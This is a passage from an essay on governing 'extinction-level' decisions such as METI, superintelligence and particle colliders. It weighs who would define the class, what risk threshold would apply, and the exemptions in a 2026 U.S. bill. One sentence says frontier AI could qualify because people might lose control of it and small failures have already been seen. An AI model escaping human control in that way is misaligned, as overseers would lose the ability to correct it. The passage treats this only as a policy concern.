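Someone would have to decide which decisions belong in Johnson's extinction-level class before anyone could oversee them. Scientists could identify possible dangers, but Denning's objection to letting one profession set humanity's tolerance for risk applies to them. The UN General Assembly would have more authority, but governments would want to keep their own projects out of that class.

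The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains such an exemption, which excludes lawful activity of the federal government from the risks the act covers. If Johnson's class had a similar exemption, it would have left out the 1945 atomic test, which Baum considered a precedent for these decisions.

The overseers would also have to distinguish decisions that could end humanity from those that would only transform it. Johnson, in an excerpt from his article reproduced in the blog post *wisdom of week 8* (2017), lists attempts to "cure" death alongside superintelligence and METI as momentous decisions that very few people are making. A cure for ageing could change society enormously without threatening human survival.

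Johnson's threshold of "even the slightest risk" makes the problem worse. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued because they feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Listening for aliens could also be dangerous if a signal contained harmful instructions and somebody followed them. Restraint carries risks too, since a ban on powerful radar would make asteroids harder to track. A rule that forbade anything with a slight risk would therefore forbid both using the radar and banning it. Johnson's proposal avoids that contradiction because he asked for oversight rather than automatic prohibition, but the overseers would have an almost endless list of cases to review.

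A quick first review could clear some projects that critics consider dangerous. Physicists answered critics of particle colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. METI and superintelligence could not pass such a review so easily, because Earth has leaked radio signals for only about a century and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

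Another solution is to raise the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers a "foreseeable and material risk", which is much narrower than Johnson's wording. Frontier AI could qualify because researchers can explain how people might lose control of it and have observed small failures of the same general kind, but METI might not, because nobody can foresee how an unknown civilization would behave. A threshold low enough to include METI would therefore cover many other activities, while a more practical one could exclude METI, the case that led Johnson to propose the class.

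The overseers could keep both METI and AI in the class by considering the benefits lost through restraint as well as the danger. They could delay an interstellar message because of a speculative fear but demand stronger evidence before delaying a useful medical AI system. They would then need to judge the benefits of each activity before deciding how much evidence to require for restricting it.
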